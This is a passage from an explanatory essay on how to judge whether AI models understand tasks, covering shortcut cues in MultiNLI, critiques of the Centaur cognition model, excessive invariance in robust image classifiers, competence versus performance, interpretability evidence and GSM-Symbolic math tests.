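- They measured how predictable each item's least likely words were. For OLMo 3 32B, the most familiar items came from the first two rounds of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia.
- They searched OLMo's public training data for runs of 13 words from the items. They found premises from 72% and 71% of the items in those two rounds, but from only 21% in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either dataset.

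The models did worse without nouns on the dataset whose source text they had seen more often, which is the opposite of what memorization predicts. Within each dataset, having seen the premise didn't help either. Of 80 comparisons between items with and without a match, only seven showed a statistically reliable difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and those seven went in both directions. The search for matches would have missed paraphrased copies.

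#### Cues in the hypothesis

The other explanation is that the remaining words reveal the answer. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 54.3% of MultiNLI correctly. Its most useful cues include "not", "no" and "never", which people often use when they write a contradiction.

OLMo and Qwen3.8 also lost the fewest points on the items this classifier got right. OLMo 3 32B's drop was 7.5 points smaller on these items than on the rest when the nouns were missing, and 18.1 points smaller when the whole premise was missing. When only the nouns and verbs were kept, which removes the negations, the drop was instead 2.3 to 4.4 points larger on these items. Most of the other models didn't show this pattern on MultiNLI.

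The researchers then built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. For most items, two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses that either imitated MultiNLI's style or avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers chose the intended answer. This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 that avoided those cues, plus 52 pairs taken from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

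Without nouns, all eight large models retained more on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained less on the MultiNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). The items were new, so memorization can't explain this. Grok 4.7 also retained more with the cues (50%) than without them (42%).

This is good evidence that the models use the cues, but the cues don't account for all the performance that remained without nouns. Without nouns, the gap between the two styles ranged from 4 to 25 points across models, and every model kept more than a third of its above-chance performance on the cue-free items. Verbs and adjectives carry real information about whether two sentences conflict, and the items may contain cues that nobody has noticed. The styles also differed in other ways, such as the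 length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one volunteer's label.

The results also don't show that the models fail to understand the sentences. They scored 93–98% on *intact* cue-free items, so they can evidently draw the inference when they have the words for it. But as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed, a high score on MultiNLI does little to raise the probability that a model understands, because it could also do well by using cues.

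A model may also be robust because it already knows the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions that come with passages of evidence. With the passages removed, five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well they ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions. The questions' wording gave few clues to the answers, so the most likely explanation is that the models knew some medicine. That knowledge is useful, but it is different from the ability to read evidence. Broad training data can have a similar effect, as it did when CLIP succeeded with sketches.

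### Predicting people's choices without the task

The same method has raised doubts about Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, trained an existing Llama model further on more than 10 million decisions by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data and did well on some new tasks, often better than models that psychologists had designed for a particular experiment. Binz and colleagues concluded that a single model might capture many aspects of human thought.

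Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether it needed to know what the task was. They picked the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. In one of these, participants see trees with different numbers of leaves and branches, and learn which kinds to plant in each of two gardens. The input to Centaur consists of instructions and a running record of what the participant saw, chose and earned. Liu and Ding changed it in three ways:

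- They deleted the instructions and kept the record.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever the context.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves, leaving a bare sequence of letters.

They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A prediction with $p = 0.8$ scores 0.22, while an even guess between two options scores 0.69.

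Each of the three changes made Centaur's fit significantly worse on all four tasks, so it did use the missing text. But with the instructions deleted or replaced, it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues.

Some of the three changes support this conclusion better than others. Without the instructions, the record still describes the trees, the choices and the points, and a person could work out most of the task from that. The order to answer "J" is also a questionable test. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and if the record shows the participant pressing other keys, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the order. The bare sequence of choices is much stronger evidence,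 since it contains no description of the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025) found the same thing with different changes in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when it received no task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when it couldn't see earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reconstructs both sets of tests and reports that one of Xie and Zhu's inputs kept only two sentences of text and a series of numbers from a nine-point scale.

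People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, so their past choices are a good way to predict the next one. Using them becomes a shortcut only if someone takes the predictions as evidence that Centaur models how people *think about the task*. Even then, the cause of the success is uncertain. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that a repeated choice may reflect what a person has learned about the rewards, a habit of repeating choices regardless of the outcome, or both. It also cautions that removing inputs doesn't reveal a unique internal algorithm.

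Centaur's makers had not replied to questions about the criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the wider research program survives, since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still does best with its full input. But he thought they had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Liu and Ding didn't test whether Centaur's success on new kinds of experiment depends on the same cues.

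### Ignoring changes that matter

In the studies of MultiNLI and Centaur, models answered well without information they should have needed. This is a form of excessive invariance, in which a model keeps the same answer after a change to the input that should have changed the answer or made the question unanswerable. Developers can also accidentally introduce this fault when they train a model to be robust.

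Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the problem for image classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the model's label for an image $x$, and $\mathcal{O}(x)$ the label that people would give it. Start with an image that the model gets right, and change it to $x^*$ within a budget $\epsilon$. The change exposes one of two errors:

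$$\text{oversensitive:}\quad f(x^*) \neq f(x), \quad \text{although } \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

$$\text{excessively invariant:}\quad f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \text{although } \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$$

Adversarial training targets only oversensitivity. It relies on the assumption that no change within the perturbation budget alters an image's correct label, so it penalizes the model whenever its answer changes. If a change does alter the correct label, the training rewards the model for keeping the old label, which is now wrong.

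In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. Suppose that sliding the same 3 slightly to one side changes 100 pixels (an invented figure), although it is obviously still a 3. No pixel budget gets both cases right, because training with a budget below 100 doesn't protect the model from errors on the shifted 3, and training with a budget of 20 or more requires the model to classify the 5 as a 3.

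The same difficulty arises whenever an image is closer to one with a different meaning than to one with the same meaning. A better measure of distance would remove this difficulty, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure is as hard as solving the original task, because a program that had one could label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbor.

In one experiment, researchers altered images of handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit, and had 40 people label the results. They then tested classifiers on the images that people now read as a different digit. When the attack changed only a few pixels, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new human labels 80% of the time. Three robust classifiers that were meant to tolerate changes of this kind agreed only 38–58% of the time. Among adversarially trained models, those trained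 to tolerate larger changes more often missed a real change of digit.

One of the models had a certificate guaranteeing 87% accuracy on test digits as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, and for many of these images the correct answer had changed.

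Ordinary test scores don't reveal the fault because the dataset contains only clean, centered digits, few of which lie between two digits. In such a dataset, some cues predict the label and withstand large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 even under heavy noise, though having many bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8. Requiring a model to be robust can therefore push it toward a shortcut if the shortcut is harder to disturb than the intended rule.

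Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made robust models agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary classifier. A limit of 0.4 lets each pixel change by about 102 brightness levels, far more than the eight in the standard CIFAR-10 test. The researchers used digits because, in 2020, no other dataset had models that could withstand changes that large. But Bartoldson and colleagues' study of attacked images suggests that the mismatch between models and people persists at the eight-level limit.

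### Robust classifiers and human judgments

Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near the images it trains on. It doesn't directly teach the model where to place the boundary between frogs and trucks in images farther away. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers place these boundaries where people do.

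Researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and built images on which two of them disagreed. For each pair of classifiers, they took two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and used a search program to adjust the input to an image generator until one classifier confidently answered "lion" and the other "race car". With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this produced 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Each image was judged by ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the same two labels.

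On images designed to expose their weaknesses, the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

The experiment's design partly determined this result. On every image, the two targeted classifiers gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and the four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%. But an individual classifier could still score far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human choices using one classifier's categories, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. Real people's choices did not consistently favor any of the four classifiers.

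The researchers also found evidence of a wider mismatch when they tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had no part in making the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The original four classifiers scored 64.6–72.0% on images built to expose one another. Among the 17, the more robust models didn't agree more closely with people.

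These figures describe unusual images, since the search kept only those on which two robust classifiers disagreed. Agreement on ordinary photographs would be much higher. All the classifiers were also trained for one dataset and one kind of perturbation. Reznik and colleagues accept other studies' finding that adversarial training brings models closer to human vision in some respects. But a model can share some of people's sensitivities and still classify many unfamiliar images differently from people.

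Disagreement with people doesn't show that a classifier lacks understanding. A generated image that looks partly like a lion and partly like a race car doesn't show a real object, so there is no fact about what it shows beyond what people say. A classifier could have a coherent concept of each class and apply it to such images differently than people do. Two participants in this study disagreed with each other on nearly one image in five, and that is little reason to think that either doesn't know what a lion is. Disagreement with people still counts for more here than in some other tasks, because ImageNet's labels are human categories and a classifier's job is to apply them as people do. If a model that reads X-rays disagreed with radiologists, the patients' later diagnoses could show that the model was right.

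## How a model can understand a task and still fail variations of it

People often fail tests on things they know. An exam candidate may be ill or misread a question, so one bad result doesn't show that they learned nothing. A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Its failure on a variation of a task is strong evidence of missing understanding only if the other explanations are weak.

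### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, how it behaves when using that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs the same distinction. Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and they lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. They know the grammar, but limited memory and attention keep them from always applying it. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

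Psychologists who study infants often have to work out whether a baby fails at something because it doesn't understand or for some other reason. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea what gravity will do. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in midair, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. They seem to have expected unsupported objects to fall, and their poor motor control had hidden this expectation.

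Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. Human vision is sharp only at the center of gaze, while an image classifier may receive a picture that is equally sharp throughout. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can usually describe a picture as they like. Firestone's three guidelines are to put humanlike limits on the machine, put machinelike limits on the people, and fit the task to each. Reznik and colleagues followed the second guideline by having people choose between the same two labels as the classifiers.

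Saying that a model "knows" something may seem to beg the question, and Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They point out that researchers usually apply this distinction to language models only to warn that a good score may not reflect competence, though a bad score may not reflect incompetence either.

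### Two errors in judging models

Millière and Rathkopf call the first error "auxiliary oversight". It is the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the capacity being tested, when something else may have kept the model from using that capacity.

In a well-known example, language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Software splits text into tokens before a language model receives it, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. To answer correctly, the model must have learned that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limitation of perception and say it supports no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive capacities. A person who had only ever heard a word spoken might also miscount its letters.

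Such obstacles make a failure weaker evidence against understanding. In the invented example with Bayes' rule, failing a test lowered the probability of understanding from 50% to 11%, because a model that understood would fail only 10% of the time. If a side demand made a model that understood fail 60% of the time, the same result would lower the probability only to 43%.

Millière and Rathkopf say that a genuine side demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity under test. They take their main example from Hu and Frank, who studied whether language models follow grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. One method is to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Models often did better with the second method, since a model can follow a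 rule without being good at answering questions about it.

A skill that is incidental to one test can be what another test measures. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to say what MNO becomes. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as people on such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' performance dropped when they reordered the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. That is a reasonable excuse in a test of analogy, but it wouldn't excuse the strawberry error, because that question tests counting.

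A model may also fail because it does too little computation for the problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it ranked the wrong answer, "jars", higher, but after more repetitions it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Its parameters didn't change, so the early mistake doesn't show that it couldn't solve the problem.

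The second error, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's successful strategy because people would do the task differently. Suppose a model adds numbers by a general procedure that no school teaches. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this difference alone is no reason to deny that the model can add. They would deny that a model can add if it only looked up memorized sums.

### People's mistakes as a comparison

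Critics of language models sometimes hold them to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

Grzankowski and colleagues use known human errors to argue that failing a task doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and early or small language models often made the same mistake. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep" when it wasn't there. People also sometimes judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of the events alone. Psychologists conclude from this last error only that people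 use a different method in some situations, not that they can't reason about probability.

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a failure often cited against language models may be similar. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "that boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. This is excessive invariance, as is answering "two" to the question about Moses. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly.

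These comparisons show that a model can make a few striking errors and still have a capacity. The comparisons are not evidence that a model has the capacity, and they matter less as the errors become more common. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a capacity.

Whether a failure counts against a capacity can depend on how humanlike the capacity has to be. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, but if belief requires only making simple assertions, even a basic chatbot has some. A critic therefore needs to say which definition the test assumes.

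### Shared errors in everyday reasoning

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on short problems about everyday events. One problem reads, "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove." The participant chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 433 problems covered 11 categories, such as changes in an object's state and directions relative to a person or the compass. Participants had to identify either the likely outcome of an event or, when given the outcome, a missing part of the situation that led to it. Each person answered 55 problems.

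People were right 71% of the time, while two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, but its pattern of errors matched people's best. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy.

Details that should have made no difference changed people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. With stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. People also did better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object such as a painting (58%), and the models showed the same difference.

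Carelessness doesn't explain most of these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 people some of the same problems twice. Accuracy on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and people gave reasons for their wrong answers.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each problem, they wrote three versions that reversed the correct answer by changing an important relation, such as replacing "North" with "South", and three that changed only a detail, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". They copied each head's activity from a changed version into the original and measured how far the model's preference moved. This separated heads that responded mostly to a problem's structure from those that responded mostly to its content.

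The models had both content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's, while switching off the structure-sensitive ones did less damage than switching off heads at random. The overall result held across the 15 top models in this analysis. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning probably relies heavily on pattern matching too.

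The study looked inside only the models, so its evidence about people is indirect. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Some of the apparent errors may be sensible guesses about what a speaker means. If someone mentions a stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove, a listener may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The strongest models also made fewer of the mistakes people made, so the result may not apply to them.

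The study still weakens critics' common argument that a model isn't really reasoning if changing an irrelevant word changes its answer. Applied consistently, this standard would imply that people aren't really reasoning either. But Studdiford and Lupyan argue that errors this consistent reflect how the reasoning normally works, though people can often step back and notice a mistake. So the study doesn't support the view that such errors merely hide a sound underlying competence.

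### Fragile features that predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn patterns in images that people can't see but that do predict the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead interpreted adversarial examples as evidence that models lack understanding.

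They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly* useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image:

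$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose the shape of an animal and a faint texture both have a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If an attacker can change the shape feature by at most 0.1, its correlation stays at 0.4 or higher. If the attacker can change the texture feature by up to 0.8, its correlation can fall to −0.3, so that it indicates the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors the shape, because both features are equally useful on unaltered images.

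#### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether fragile features really carry information, the researchers built training sets in which almost nothing else could help a classifier. Given a picture of a dog, for example, they might choose the class "cat", alter the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier would call it a cat, and label it "cat". A person would still clearly see a dog with the wrong label. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new classifier on it as usual, and tested that classifier on unaltered images with correct labels.

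They chose the new labels in two ways. In the random version, each image got a randomly chosen class, so its visible contents were almost useless for predicting its label. In the fixed version, every image of one class got the same new class, so all dogs might become "cats". The visible contents then predicted the label in training, but a network that learned to call dog-shaped things cats would misclassify ordinary dogs on the test.

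| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered images from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The networks trained on apparently wrong labels did far better, so the tiny alterations must have contained information about real cats and dogs. In the random version, the alterations might also have added a trace of the new class's visible features, which Gabriel Goh found could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed version is more convincing because its visible features pointed to the wrong class.

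In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a set of images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate and fairly robust. The fragility of ordinary classifiers therefore comes partly from the data.

The theory also helps explain why one altered image often fools networks with different designs. The networks may have learned the same fragile features. Attacks made for the original network more easily fooled the designs that had learned more from the relabeled images.

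Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use them, and networks trained on those examples couldn't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn from images that look mislabeled, but treats examples like Nakkiran's as a separate category, "adversarial bugs".

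#### Is using them a misunderstanding?

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because people decided which changes to an image shouldn't matter. Ears and a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this view, calling the classifier confused is mechanistic chauvinism, because it faults the classifier for relying on different patterns than people do.

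That defense only partly succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf themselves require a general strategy for competence, and fragile features are general only in a limited way. They work on new images from the same source, so the classifier hasn't simply memorized its training set. But they fail under tiny changes, and the experiment didn't test whether they work on photographs from a new camera or a different collection. It also didn't establish whether the patterns come from the animals themselves, as fine fur would, or from how people took and stored the pictures, which someone who holds the causal reading of understanding would need to know.

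Whether a model that fails variations of a task still understands it also depends on the task. If a model could detect a disease from a texture in X-rays that no radiologist can see, it would have learned something real about the disease, though it would be unsafe to use wherever noise could erase the texture. Relying on such a feature is harder to excuse in a classifier whose job is to say what people see in a picture, because a feature invisible to people can't be what they mean by "dog".

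### Can "competence" excuse any failure?

If competence means success under ideal conditions, someone who claims that a model is competent can respond to every failure by saying the conditions weren't ideal. No result could then count against the claim, and we couldn't use it to predict anything about what the model will do.

A good excuse avoids this by naming the obstacle and predicting which failures will disappear when testers remove it. If tokens cause the strawberry error, typing the word with spaces between its letters should help, because each letter then usually gets its own token. If the model still miscounts, the tokens weren't the only problem.

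Such predictions can fail, as an experiment with a chimpanzee shows. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they might have the capacity for language and merely lack the right vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Firestone recounts that Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because Nim failed even when he didn't need to speak, it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

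In other cases, a model's failure has turned out to come from how it was tested. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. In the study of everyday reasoning, people's second attempts served as the same kind of test, and inattention did not explain their errors.

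A change that removes an obstacle can also reveal the answer. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, one worked example sharply improved language models' scores on HANS. The example may have clarified the task, or it may have taught the models something they lacked. A tester could separate these explanations by using examples that show the task's format but not the rule, then checking whether the improvement extends to other kinds of sentence.

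### Looking inside the model

Another way to check an excuse is to look for the blocked capacity inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf call this the most direct way to find out whether a side factor caused a failure. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz go further in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, using internal evidence to say what kinds of understanding a model has. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers:

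- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers found an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model claimed to *be* the bridge, so the feature affected its answers.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, built an internal record of which squares each player held. When researchers edited this record, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board.
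- *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

#### The network that learned to add

Their main example of principled understanding is a small network trained on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps around to 13. Researchers trained the network on some of the 12,769 possible sums and their answers, without giving it the rule, and tested it on the rest.

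At first it memorized the training sums and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Neel Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle, add the angles, and compare the result with every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big)$$

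Each $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With $k = 1$, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but the neighboring answer 14 scores 0.998, too close to distinguish reliably. With $k = 40$ (chosen for illustration), 14 scores −0.61, but 30 scores 0.99. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 13 a total of 2, compared with 1.58 for 30 and 0.39 for 14. The network used five frequencies, and their combined scores make the correct answer stand out.

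The network learned in three phases. It memorized the training sums, then formed the general procedure, and finally discarded the memorized answers because training penalized large parameters. Its accuracy on unseen sums peaked only in the last phase. For a while, the network had the right procedure but still got new sums wrong because its memorized answers interfered. Anyone who judged it by its test scores would have concluded that it had only memorized. The researchers could tell that it had done more because they switched off everything except the circuit for the general procedure and measured how well that circuit did.

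The best evidence that a model can have a competence it doesn't show comes from a one-layer network that learned a single task, so we can't tell from it how often the same thing happens in large models.

#### Several mechanisms at once

Large models seldom complete the last phase so neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general procedures. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few moves remain.

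The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, whatever the argument is about. But other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override it. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

This helps explain why robustness is uneven. A rewording can leave the correct answer unchanged but strengthen a shortcut, so that the model follows the sound procedure on one version and the shortcut on another. A failure then shows that the procedure didn't control the answer in that case, but the model may still have it. A success may also have come from several crude mechanisms that happened to agree. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell, even from broad success, whether a model relies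 on a few unifying principles, and that a model that has a principle mixed in with shortcuts doesn't deserve the trust we'd give someone who reliably used that principle.

People also rely on shortcuts, as the Moses illusion shows. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people have a distinctive ability to override these shortcuts and look for simpler, unifying explanations. The study of everyday reasoning suggests that people often don't use this ability, but it still matters when someone points out a mistake.

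#### What internal evidence can't yet show

Finding a circuit doesn't prove that a model depends on it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to a network's behavior. Interventions such as editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are a better test, but they cover only the inputs researchers try.

The tools are also unreliable. Many of the features found in large models come from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate a model's overlapping internal signals. Beckmann and Queloz note that these features may not generalize to new data, may split one concept into several, or may be statistical artifacts. The clearest successes involve small, closed problems. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, so a model's ability to track the board is weak evidence that it could track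 events in the wider world.

Even a complete description of a model's workings wouldn't settle what counts as understanding. A pocket calculator also contains a general procedure for addition, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure by compressing examples, while engineers built the calculator's. This difference is real, but it concerns where the procedures came from. If the procedures were identical, inspecting how the two devices work now wouldn't reveal the difference.

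## What tests of current language models show

Language models still get some easy questions wrong, and the reasons for these mistakes matter more for judging understanding than the number does. If the mistakes are slips, they should be scattered, and a second try should often fix them. If a model lacks a capacity, it should fail most versions of a task that needs it. If it relies on familiar wording, its mistakes should cluster on altered versions of well-known questions, and its wrong answers should often be correct for the original questions. Human scores on the same questions also matter, because a mistake that people also make is weak evidence that models in particular don't understand.

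### School mathematics problems with new numbers

The best-known test of this kind used GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Every version requires the same steps as the original, so a model that solves the original by working through those steps should solve the other versions too.

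GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on math problems and on new versions with changed names, numbers or both. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, though the average drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy also varied among the 50 sets of new versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B.

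Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They added that nobody would expect such uneven results from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. Accuracy also dropped when they made the problems longer, for example by adding a discount to a question about the price of a phone call. That is weaker evidence, since longer problems are harder for people too.

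Later work found that the drops were less general than they seemed. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* used the paper as a case study in gaps in statistical analysis. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. The comparison uses only 100 original problems, so a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 50 versions of a problem also aren't independent, since they share its difficulty. After allowing for this, the researchers found a statistically reliable change in only eight of the 20 models.

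They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. A model that gets 4 × 3 right and 48 × 37 wrong has trouble with arithmetic, but it may still pick the right numbers to multiply. Adjusting for the size of the numbers explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was also no longer statistically reliable under any of the four other prompt formats the researchers tried.

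A test with 100 original problems can miss a real drop, so the other 12 models may also have been affected. Still, these results undermine the claim that language models in general failed when the numbers changed.

### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the added detail is that five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems of this kind, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. For several models, even including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt didn't restore accuracy.

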